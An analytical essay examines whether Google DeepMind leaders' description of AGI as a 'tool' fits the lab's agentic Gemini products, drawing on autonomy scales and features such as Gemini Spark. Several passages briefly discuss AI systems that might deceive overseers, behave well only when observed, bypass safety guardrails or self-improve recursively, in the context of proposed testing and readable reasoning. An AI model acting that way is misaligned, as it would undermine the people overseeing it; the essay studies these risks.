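# Google DeepMind's Agents and World Models, and Its Leaders' Description of AGI as a Tool

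## What do Google DeepMind's leaders mean when they call AGI a tool?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game programmer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded it as DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Two of its systems became famous outside the field. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work.

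Today the laboratory's main product is Gemini, a family of general AI models that handle text, images, sound and video. Gemini answers questions in Google's chatbot, and most of the company's agents run on it. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal it has been given. For example, a chatbot might explain how to book a train ticket, while an agent would open the booking site and go through the steps itself. Google DeepMind also builds world models, which are trained to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. One of these, Genie 3, generates interactive scenes, and Google says such models can help AI understand reality.

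DeepMind has aimed to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, from the start. In a talk that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Hassabis recalled the plan he took to investors in 2010, which was to solve intelligence, meaning build AGI, and then "use it to solve everything else". Companies define AGI differently, and Hassabis's definition is demanding. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". A system that could do most paid work but never had an original scientific idea would fall short. One test Hassabis proposes is to train a model only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. At Stanford in May 2026, he said he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year.

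When Hassabis explains what AGI would be for, he tends to call it a tool. A tool in the ordinary sense works only when a person uses it, serves that person's aim, and leaves the person to decide what to do with the result. A microscope fits this description, but it is less obvious that the many agents Google DeepMind builds do. Both ideas appear on Google DeepMind's home page, which describes AI as potentially "one of humanity's most useful inventions" and introduces Gemini with the words "Build intelligent agents".

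### Who speaks for the organisation

Most of the statements that call AGI a tool come from Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. He then became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president, not chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. Nolan describes the change as formalising Hassabis's shift from day-to-day management to AGI strategy and science.

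Hassabis was chief executive when he called AGI a tool in the first half of 2026, so he was describing his own organisation's work. He can still publish such views through the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, including one of his. He wrote the institute's introduction with his co-founder Shane Legg and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. But Kavukcuoglu, under Pichai, is now responsible for what Gemini becomes, and both men emphasise agents when they discuss it. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) welcomed the audience of Google's developer conference in May to "the agentic Gemini era". In September, Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, drew on an interview with Kavukcuoglu to describe Gemini as moving beyond giving answers and towards getting things done for its users.

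An "agentic" product could also be a tool, because "agentic" describes how a product works, while "tool" may describe only what it is for. Whether the two descriptions are consistent depends on whether Hassabis also uses "tool" to describe how AGI would work.

### What the word can claim

He could mean several things by "tool". The mildest is that AGI exists to serve human purposes, such as curing diseases. He could also mean that people choose the goals, so that a scientist picks the question and the AI works on it. A stricter meaning is that the system acts only when someone uses it. He could also be denying that AI is a companion, or a being of any kind. Each of these claims might apply only to the next few years.

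A reader can easily accept one of these and reject the rest. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes and goes where the owner wants to go. But it also decides for itself when to stop at a kerb and refuses commands that would lead the owner into traffic, and nobody doubts that it is a being. So even if Hassabis shows that AGI will serve human purposes, he has not shown whether it will wait for instructions.

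The claims also differ in how much they would constrain what Google builds. Almost any company could say that its product serves human purposes, whatever the product did. The claim that AI acts only when someone uses it would rule out an assistant that keeps working while its owner is asleep. Readers who find the word "tool" reassuring probably understand it in this stricter sense, or at least as meaning that people choose the goals.

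### The interviews of 2025 and 2026

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis told Perrigo that building AI was his way of understanding the world. He planned to build a tool, which would be interesting in itself, and then use it to study chemistry, physics and biology, so "tool" here describes AI's purpose.

Later in the same interview, Hassabis uses "tool" more broadly. Asked about jobs, he predicted that people would manage "a set of agents that are doing the mundane stuff", perhaps the background research, while the person still wrote the final article or came up with the idea for the research paper. He summed up this next phase as "humans super-powered by these amazing tools". The tools here are the agents, and managing agents means letting them get on with the work. So at least in this interview, Hassabis must have meant "tool" to include systems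 that act when no one is using them. He still expected people to supply the idea and the reason for pursuing it.

He also seemed to place AGI after this phase. He described the super-powered humans, then said "But then AGI, when it can do many many things", and raised the problem of how to share the gains fairly. He discussed control separately, as one of his two main worries. He said AI would become "more autonomous, more agent-based" over the next few years and asked how people could "stay in charge of those systems", which he called an extremely difficult challenge. He treats human control as something researchers have yet to secure, which suggests that it isn't part of what he means by a tool.

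In the same conversation, Hassabis discussed the universal assistant, then in development as Project Astra, which he wanted people to carry with them on a phone or a pair of glasses. He explained why it would need to know its user well by comparing it to his own human assistants, who know him better than he knows himself and work with him as a team. People do not usually talk about their tools this way. The comparison was about usefulness, and it would be a stretch to read a theory of machine minds into it. But it does not support reading "tool" to mean that AI will never be like a companion.

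The clearest statement on record is in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In a friendly conversation, Manyika, a senior colleague at Google, asked Hassabis whether AI is "a tool, a collaborator, something altogether different", and did not press him on his answer. Hassabis replied that for "the next decade or so" people should think of AI as an amazing tool for scientists, one that does number crunching, pattern matching and lower-level coding. Conjectures and hypotheses "are going to come from the human experts", whom the tools might make ten or a hundred times more efficient. Beyond that decade or so, he found it hard to say anything with certainty, "but perhaps these systems will become more like collaborators".

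This answer is the strongest support Hassabis has given in print for the claim that people choose the goals, and it is also where he most plainly says that the claim holds only for a limited time. But he was talking about AI in science, so the answer is little evidence about an assistant that handles someone's email. He was also partly giving advice about how people should think about AI, and people can think of something as a tool long after it has stopped behaving like one.

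A bigger difficulty is that Hassabis's own definition of AGI requires it to do the job he reserves for human experts during the tool years. Earlier in the interview with Manyika, he said that any candidate for AGI would have to be capable of "coming up with a useful novel hypothesis or conjecture". He expects AGI in about 2030, but the tool years, a decade from early 2026, run to about 2036. For five or six years, then, scientists would still be supposed to supply the hypotheses, even though AI systems could propose them as well as the best scientists.

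Hassabis's answer in *Daedalus* can be read in two ways. He may have meant that people will go on choosing the hypotheses after AGI arrives, because they want to or because institutions require it. In that case, "tool" describes a decision that people will have to keep making, despite the temptation to leave the choice to an AGI that is better at it. Or he may have been thinking only of AI that falls short of AGI, in which case the description doesn't apply to AGI itself. The interview doesn't settle which he meant, but the second reading fits slightly better with the order of events he gave in 2025, in which the tools come first and AGI afterwards.

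In the Stanford talk, given in May 2026 in the same week as Google's developer conference, Hassabis again described his life's mission as building "the ultimate tool for science". He wanted to help the best scientists and experts make faster progress on the questions they were already tackling. His main example was AlphaFold, which about three million researchers in 190 countries use. A biologist looks up a protein, gets a predicted structure with a confidence score for each part, and decides what to do with it. AlphaFold does nothing until someone consults it, and it is a tool by any of the meanings above.

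AlphaFold is not AGI, and Hassabis was careful to distinguish the two. He told the Stanford audience that, ideally, he would have built AGI slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Meanwhile, researchers would have used parts of the technology to build specialised systems like AlphaFold and cure diseases with them. Commercial chatbots ended that hope by turning general models into a business and starting a race. His best example of AI as a tool therefore comes from an approach that, by his own account, the field left. This weakens the example as evidence about AGI. People can use AlphaFold as a tool because it answers only one kind of question, a limit that isn't built into a general system.

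Hassabis gave another time limit in the same talk when he said that students who learned to use AI well would be "super powered" for at least the next ten years, but that it was "hard to predict beyond that". He thought AGI was close partly because agents had become useful in people's work that year. A few days later, he told a journalist that AI agents were a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), published on 26 May. He added that all the leading laboratories were focused on systems that speed up their own development, but that so far there was only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive.

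Soft self-improvement still sounds like ordinary tool use, because an engineer makes the improvements with better equipment. The practice run is harder to reconcile with calling AGI a tool. People practise for something of the same kind, so the remark suggests that Hassabis expects AGI to be an agent, or at least to act like one. His co-founder Legg explicitly defines AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, if the blog post *Google just rewrote the rules for AGI* reports him correctly. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), also at Google, suggest that AGI may instead arrive as societies of agents, with abilities that no single model has.

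### The essay of July 2026

Hassabis's most considered public statement is his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay mainly proposes a new American standards body to test the most capable AI models. The word "tool" appears once, near the end, where he writes that AGI could be "the ultimate tool" for science and medicine and could also bring large gains in productivity and growth.

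The essay says AGI "has the potential to be" the ultimate tool, and its next sentence says the field must first get the technical foundations right, using rigorous scientific methods under a shared global framework. Read this way, "tool" describes what AGI will be if that work goes well, and the essay doesn't promise that outcome otherwise.

Hassabis makes quite different comparisons elsewhere in the essay, likening AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and writing that people have "found a way to make sand think". He also warns that "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" are approaching, and that people will need robust safeguards to keep control of them. A recursively self-improving system helps to build a better version of itself, which then does the same, so progress depends less and less on human engineers.

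His proposals suggest what he thinks could go wrong. Laboratories would at first voluntarily share new models with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass tests before its maker could sell it in the United States. Some tests concern misuse by people, such as getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others would check agents for "attempts to bypass safety guardrails or signs of deception". Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that humans can read. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

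The tests for misuse and the general call for caution can fit the description of AGI as a tool. A nuclear reactor is a tool for making electricity, and nobody concludes from its elaborate safeguards that it has goals. The tests for deception fit the description less well. They check whether a system is behaving well only because it is being observed, which engineers don't check when they inspect a reactor for cracks and faulty valves. Such a test makes sense only if the system might work against the people who are supposed to be directing it, and a system that might do that has, at least in practice, some aim other than theirs.

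The essay strongly supports the claim that AGI should serve human purposes. Hassabis hopes that people will choose the goals, and he proposes an institution to help bring that about. His warning about agentic systems implies that he expects AGI to act even when no one is using it. The essay leaves open whether AI is a companion or a being, and a reader could take the line about thinking sand either way. It also omits the ten-year limit from *Daedalus* and instead sets the condition that AGI will be the ultimate tool if people manage to keep control of it.

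### Kavukcuoglu's test for AGI

Kavukcuoglu describes AGI from the user's point of view. He gave an interview to the company's own podcast in November 2026, which the technology site The Decoder summarised. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, retells that summary in German, so Kavukcuoglu's exact words are uncertain, but the main idea is clear enough. He thinks no benchmark will ever show when AGI has arrived, because none captures the core of intelligence. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, much as they do with colleagues.

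Kavukcuoglu's test differs from the Einstein test because it depends on what people are willing to do with a system, while Hassabis is concerned with what the system can do. Hassabis wants both striking examples of invention and an exhaustive search for flaws before anyone announces AGI. A system could easily pass one test and fail the other. A model might rediscover general relativity even if nobody trusted it to manage their calendar. People might also come to trust a charming product that makes bad decisions, which would then count as AGI on Kavukcuoglu's measure. That seems like a real weakness, since people often trust things that have not earned it.

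The decisions people would hand over matter more for the tool language. The user of an ordinary tool decides what to do with the result, whereas Kavukcuoglu locates AGI at the point where the user stops deciding. His comparison with colleagues also recalls the *Daedalus* answer, in which Hassabis placed "collaborators" some time after the next decade. Kavukcuoglu gives no date for AGI in Schock's account, so the two men may not disagree about timing. But Kavukcuoglu treats a colleague-like relationship as the mark of AGI itself, while Hassabis spoke of it as something that might come later.

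The claim that people choose the goals is still partly true when a user leaves a small decision to an AI product. Someone who lets a colleague pick the hotel has already decided to make the trip, and can object to the hotel. Similarly, the user keeps the larger aim and gives up a detail. It becomes harder to say who is choosing as the decisions grow, or as people stop looking at them. Kavukcuoglu's answer, in Schock's retelling, is that during training Google DeepMind deliberately does not reward its agents for what they write in their reasoning. The reasoning should then be a more honest record of what an agent intends, which people can read before it acts. Someone who reads it could step in, but the decision would not automatically return to the user. Google DeepMind has already begun to hand over some decisions of its own, since agents now plan and evaluate part of the experiments for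 the next Gemini model.

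## What separates a tool from an agent?

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling on a definition, as Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The label can cover a chatbot that calls a search engine as well as a system that pursues a goal over many steps. So a company that calls its product an agent tells readers little about how much a person still decides. The word "tool" is no more informative, since it may refer only to a system's purpose.

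### The levels of autonomy

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, have published a scale that deals directly with control. *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades capability and autonomy separately. The capability grades compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median adult, an "Exceptional" one matches the top 1%, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can earn its grade on one narrow task or across a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow because it does one task better than any scientist.

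The autonomy levels describe how a person and an AI system divide the work:

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Typing in a text editor |
| 1: AI as a tool | The person fully controls the task and hands routine parts of it to the AI | Checking grammar, translating a sign |
| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI does a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents |
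| 3: AI as a collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals and tasks | Training at chess with a chess program |
| 4: AI as an expert | The AI leads, while the person gives guidance and feedback or does some sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery, as in protein folding |
| 5: AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant |

On Morris and colleagues' scale, "tool" is Level 1, one step above using no AI, and "agent" is Level 5, the top. When Hassabis told *Daedalus* that AI would do number crunching and lower-level coding for scientists, he was describing something close to Level 1. The scale's example of Level 5 is an AI assistant, which is more awkward for Google because it is building a universal assistant. In their 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues still marked such assistants "not yet unlocked". But being called an assistant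 doesn't necessarily put Google's product at Level 5, since an assistant that drafted emails and left its user to send them would rank much lower.

The protein folding example looks misplaced. It appears at Level 4, where the AI leads and the person helps, but AlphaFold only responds to biologists' requests, which puts it at Level 1 or at most Level 2. Morris and colleagues may have been thinking of how much of the intellectual work the system does. AlphaFold does nearly all of it, but that doesn't put it in charge, just as doing all the arithmetic doesn't put a calculator in charge.

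In their account, greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it. They thought AI would probably work well as a consultant once it matched the chatbots of 2023, and as a full agent only once a general system reached the Exceptional grade or higher. But people can always choose a lower level of autonomy. For example, even once cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners and people who drive for pleasure will still need cars that don't. The paper makes the same point about AGI: "We may develop an AGI, but choose not to deploy it autonomously".

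So the idea of an AGI that works as a tool is not contradictory. On this account, however, whether a system is a tool depends on how people have set it up, and they could change that setup at any time without changing the model.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) develops this point by treating autonomy as a choice that developers make. It imagines giving an agent one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and varies the user's role while keeping the agent's model and software fixed. An "operator" plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. A "collaborator" splits the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A "consultant" comments on a plan that the agent carries out. An "approver" hears from the agent only when it needs a password or a signature. An "observer" can read the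 logs and press an emergency off-switch. The levels resemble Google DeepMind's, but the names here describe the user's role, so the "consultant" is the person.

Developers can also give a weak system a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Companies have also given agents a lot of autonomy without waiting for an Exceptional AGI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and placed the browser agents among them at the approver and observer levels. Morris and colleagues could still be right, because they were predicting when full autonomy would work well, and companies can sell a product before it does. But these examples show that a system's capability is a poor guide to how much autonomy its developer has given it.

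### Why one scale is not enough

Agents differ in more than autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades them on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so this framework also comes partly from inside the organisation.

Autonomy, in their sense, is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to change things, which depends on both where a system operates and what it can do there. A program in a simulation affects only the simulation, a chatbot affects the world through the people who read its answers, and a robot can act on objects directly. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim directly to balancing and ordering many sub-goals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

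Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that could operate other software, the same autonomy grade of 3, so autonomy alone would not distinguish them. But AlphaGo scores 1 on both efficacy and generality, because it can only play Go and the most a mistake can do is lose a game. Claude scores 3 on both. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 on generality. ChatGPT-3.5, with no access to other software, scores 3 on generality but 2 on autonomy and efficacy, because it depends on people to start each task and to act on what it writes.

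These profiles can change quickly, even when the model stays the same. For example, a chatbot's efficacy rises when a developer connects it to a browser and a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want. A fully autonomous game-player in a sealed simulation might meet those conditions, but an assistant with access to someone's email could not, because its effects would not be contained.

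None of the four dimensions measures whose goal a system is pursuing, which matters a great deal in deciding whether it is a tool. The top grade for goal complexity comes closest because it covers systems that generate their own goals, but it combines a goal's difficulty with its source. A system could pursue an extremely complicated goal set entirely by a person, and a very simple program could choose its own goal.

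### Does intelligence require an agent?

It might seem that a highly intelligent system has to be an agent by definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned the definition into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

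The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward has a fixed limit. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one complicated environment and badly nearly everywhere else.

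In this definition, "agent" covers anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Legg and Hutter's example is a player who guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A program that always guessed "one" would also qualify, as would a chatbot that answered a single question and then waited, since the answer would be its action. They note that their framework describes the roles of agent and environment but not how either works. The environment sets the goal by determining what earns a reward.

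A company could therefore build a system that was very intelligent by this measure but only answered questions. But a high score requires planning, because an agent that considers only its next reward misses larger ones that take two or three moves to reach. A system that can plan in many environments could probably also run a laboratory or manage a calendar. People would still have to decide whether to let it, and "Levels of AGI", which Legg co-wrote, treats that decision separately from the system's capability.

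### Which of 200 compounds should a biologist test?

Suppose a biologist has 200 compounds that might stop a harmful bacterium from growing, and enough money to test 20 of them. Someone, or something, has to settle what exactly to find out, how to judge the compounds, which experiments to run and when to stop. Here is how those choices might fall at each of the Google DeepMind levels:

| Level | Question | Method | Experiments | Stopping point |
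|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Biologist | Biologist | Biologist | Biologist |
| 1: Tool | Biologist | Biologist | Biologist, using figures the AI calculates | Biologist |
| 2: Consultant | Biologist | AI, on request | Biologist, using the AI's ranking | Biologist |
| 3: Collaborator | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| 4: Expert | Biologist, with changes the AI suggests | AI, with the biologist's feedback | AI chooses, and the biologist may carry them out | AI recommends, and the biologist can object |
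| 5: Agent | Biologist at the outset, or AI | AI | AI | AI |

Without AI, she reads the literature and picks 20 compounds herself. With a tool, she might decide that the best candidates dissolve easily and resemble known antibiotics, and have software calculate both properties for all 200. With an AI consultant, she asks which compounds look best, and the AI chooses the criteria and gives her a ranked list. She may not know why one compound ranked above another, but nothing happens in the laboratory until she acts.

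A collaborator might object that a compound is useless if it also poisons human cells, and the two of them would then change the question. They would choose the first batch together and discuss the results before choosing another. At the expert level, the AI designs every batch and tells her what to put in each dish. After 14 tests, it might recommend stopping because the remaining candidates resemble the ones that failed. A full agent would order the tests from an automated laboratory, read the results, and stop when it judged the answer good enough, and she might find out only the next morning.

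Morris and colleagues do not specify who picks the question at the top level. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an AI model for mathematics and online research, includes a more precise five-level scale for experiments. At its fourth level, people set the objectives and resource limits, and the AI plans, runs and analyses one experiment after another. The AI identifies the research questions only at the fifth level. A fourth-level AI would find the biologist a way to stop the bacterium she asked about, while a fifth-level AI might conclude that the money should go to research on a different one.

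Other scales for research show how much a single grade can leave out. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) grades an agent's hypotheses, experiments and reasoning separately, then uses the lowest of the three as its overall grade. An agent that ran the 20 tests by itself but had weak ideas about what to test would get a modest grade. That grade would be a reasonable measure of its scientific ability but would understate how much work the biologist had delegated. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also considers who accepts the result, which the table does not cover. One of its levels covers research that AI carries out and people verify, so the biologist could delegate all 20 tests and still reject the answer.

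### Five tests

Products rarely fit one level neatly, so it helps to consider five questions separately: who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, who starts the work, which actions need approval, and whether a person can stop the system and undo what it has done. On each question, the more control a person keeps, the more the system is a tool.

The claim that people will choose what AGI works on is about who sets the goal, which is less clear when the goal is broad. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguishes finely specified requests from broad ones, which the system may have to break into smaller tasks itself. The biologist sets the goal whether she asks which of the 200 compounds slows the bacterium most or asks for a new antibiotic, but in the second case the AI has to choose nearly all the smaller goals along the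 way.

Only steps with effects outside the system matter, such as opening a web page or ordering a test. AlphaFold performs a huge number of calculations that no biologist selects, but that does not make it an agent. A system fails this criterion for a tool when it chooses its own actions in the world. That alone is a fairly mild failure, since people are often happy to let someone else decide how to reach their goal.

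Whether a system starts work on its own is separate from how much it can do once started. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) notes that a system might work alone for many hours after an instruction and still never start a task unprompted. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, the ordinary chat versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT took one set of actions and then waited for the next message. Six of the 30 agents, including Google's Gemini Enterprise, could instead respond to events such as a new email, with nobody involved while they worked. A person had set up the trigger, perhaps months before, but nobody had asked for that particular piece of work, whereas a tool in the strict sense would have waited for a request.

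Approval steps also vary. Staufer and colleagues found that agents for programmers asked before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. An approval step also depends on the person paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve everything without reading it, and note that an agent that can do something dangerous after one careless click is about as risky as one that never asks. The test should therefore account for what the person sees and how often the agent asks.

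A person who discovers an agent's mistake needs to be able to stop the agent and undo what it has already done. Of the 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them, though Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, which may omit a stop button that exists. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is easy to reverse, with sending one, and argue for stricter limits on irreversible acts such as financial trades and deleting a database.

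One system can pass some of these tests and fail others because its makers decide each of these things separately. A washing machine does what its owner wants and starts when its owner presses the button, but if it shrinks a jumper, the owner can't undo the damage. A spam filter starts work whenever a message arrives and never asks permission, but its owner can easily move a message back to the inbox. The biologist's overnight agent might work on her question, begin when she tells it to and ask before spending money, but still choose every test itself. She could stop it at midnight, but she couldn't recover the samples it had already used.

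The tests can give different results for the same product. Staufer and colleagues put a chatbot's ordinary chat at the lowest of Feng's levels and its "deep research" mode, in which it searches and reads for a long time by itself, at the upper three. The tests therefore apply to a product doing a particular job with particular permissions, and a new permission can change the result.

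## What is Google's universal assistant meant to do?

Google wants its Gemini app to become a single assistant that can help a person with almost anything, on whatever device is nearest. The idea goes back to Project Astra, a prototype that Google DeepMind showed in May 2024. In the demo, a user walked around an office with a phone camera running and asked questions about what was in view. When she asked whether Astra remembered where it had seen her glasses, it correctly answered that they were on a desk near a red apple. Astra could look up things no longer in view because it combined the video and speech into a timeline of events and stored it.

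A year later, in Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Hassabis promised an AI that understands its user's situation and can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". It would do everyday tasks, take over dull paperwork and recommend things the user might like. Astra had shown how an assistant could see and remember, while a separate prototype, Project Mariner, carried out tasks in a web browser. Hassabis also said that turning Gemini into a world model was a critical step, because a system that can simulate parts of the world can use the simulation to plan.

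Google's aim has hardly changed since. Hassabis ended the 2025 announcement by promising AI that was "more personal, proactive and powerful". Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (August 2026) used the same three adjectives to describe the company's goal. "Proactive" is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the description of AGI as a tool, because a proactive assistant speaks or acts without a new request.

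Suppose a woman in Chicago is planning a work trip to Tokyo. She can point her phone at a Japanese form and ask Gemini to translate it. Gemini may have saved from an earlier chat that she doesn't eat meat, and it can find her flight in her email and her meetings in her calendar. She can also tell it to watch for delays and propose a new itinerary if one occurs. Memory and access to her files help Gemini infer what she would want, and proactivity lets it use that information when she isn't there.

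### Live video and audio

Astra's camera and voice features reached the public through Gemini Live, the Gemini app's spoken mode. Users can talk to Gemini, interrupt it, and share their phone's camera or whole screen. In April 2025, camera and screen sharing were free only on the Pixel 9 and the Galaxy S25, according to heise online's *Android and iPhones*. Google soon made them free on other Android phones, and then on iPhones. Google offers Live in more than 45 languages and 150 countries. One in five Live interactions now involves the camera or the screen.

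Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* explains that the camera turns off if the user leaves the app or locks the phone, and stays off until the user turns it on again. Putting the conversation on hold also turns the camera off, but it comes back on when the conversation resumes. The mute button affects only the microphone, so Gemini still receives video from the camera or the shared screen.

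Live can also do small jobs, such as adding an event to a calendar. While Live is on screen, the user can undo most of these by tapping a button. If Live is running in the background, or the change was in one of Samsung's apps, the user has to open the app and correct the change by hand. Live is the part of the assistant closest to a tool. A conversation begins only when the user starts it, and the phone must be unlocked.

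### Memory and private files

The glasses demonstration involved memory within a single session. The Gemini app can also use what a person said in earlier chats, and this setting is on by default. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* points out that the setting stays on if the user taps "Not now" when Gemini offers wider personalisation. The user can turn it off separately.

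The wider personalisation, called Personal Intelligence, works only if the user agrees to it. It can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, photos, saved searches and YouTube history. In March 2026, Google offered it only to adults in the United States who paid for an AI plan and used Gemini in English, and it didn't work in Live. By October, Live could use past chats and some connected apps, but still only in English in the United States.

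A user can disconnect any of these apps or switch off Personal Intelligence for a single chat. It is on again in the next chat, and Gemini can still use the unpersonalised chat to personalise later ones. To stop Gemini from using a piece of information, the user has to delete every chat that mentions it and also disconnect the app it came from, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place. Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the deletion of an email.

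Memory alone doesn't make something less of a tool, since a notebook also keeps what people put in it, but it does change who supplies the details of a request. If the traveller asks for "somewhere nice near the hotel", Gemini can use a chat from the spring to work out that she wants a vegetarian restaurant. This saves her from having to say so, but if she later starts eating fish, Gemini may keep leaving out restaurants she would have liked, perhaps without her ever finding out.

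### Starting work without a fresh request

Google introduced two proactive agents at its developer conference in May 2026. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes the first, Daily Brief, as a morning digest. Once the user opts in, Daily Brief collects urgent emails and upcoming events in the background, ranks them by the user's goals and suggests what to do next. The user can adjust it by rating its briefings. Google offered it first to paying subscribers in the United States.

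The second agent, Gemini Spark, can do much more. Google describes it as an "active partner" that works on the user's behalf and under their direction. Spark runs on Google's computers, so it can keep working after the user closes a laptop or locks a phone. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains its three building blocks. A task is a goal, a schedule sets when Spark works on it, and a skill is a set of reusable instructions for how to do it. One of Google's examples of a task is planning and managing a business trip to London.

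A schedule can start at a set time, such as eight every morning, or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight. Google already offered these triggers to businesses in Gemini Enterprise, and Spark brought them to consumers.

Google first offered Gemini Spark to testers and American subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan. In July it added American subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan and Ultra subscribers in most other countries (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). It left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google gave no reason, even though Europeans pay the same prices for plans that Google promotes with Spark. On 18 November, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* that people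 could use Google's best agent, apparently Spark, without paying.

Google also upgraded the model behind the app. It announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and began adding it to the app on 13 October, according to Li's *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google offers the model to Pro and Ultra subscribers and promotes its reasoning and its ability to write software as an agent (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). A better model may handle longer and harder tasks, but Google still decides separately when the assistant may start work and when it must ask the user first.

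On phones, Gemini can carry out tasks in more than 40 popular Android apps. In November, Google's Pixel 10 phones gained more of these abilities, including ordering groceries, booking rides and reserving restaurant tables (Keverenge, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*, 2026). The same update expanded Proactive Gemini Actions, which offers help suited to what the user is doing. Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that a Motorola phone would also get the wider set of features. For its search engine, Google has built "information agents" that monitor a topic in the background and send the user updates (eWeek, *Google’s May 2026 AI Updates Reveal Its Biggest Gemini Expansion Yet*, 2026).

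It is hard to tell how many people delegate work to Gemini in these ways. The app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 900 million a year later and more than a billion by August 2026. But SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that Google hasn't explained what counts as an active user or how many users pay. Gemini also comes built into Android and Chrome, so many people never chose to install it. Spark was still only for subscribers when Google announced that Gemini had a billion users, so most of them had probably never given it a task.

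### Whose interests should an assistant serve?

Researchers at Google DeepMind began studying such assistants before Google sold them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people use through ordinary language. Its function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas, in line with the user's expectations. Hassabis promised something close to this a year later.

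The definition refers to what users expect, which includes more than what they ask for. The traveller might never mention that her flight should land before her first meeting, but she would be annoyed if Gemini booked one that landed after it. An assistant that followed only explicit instructions would often be useless. One that tries to meet its user's expectations has to guess them, and those guesses matter more as it does more without asking.

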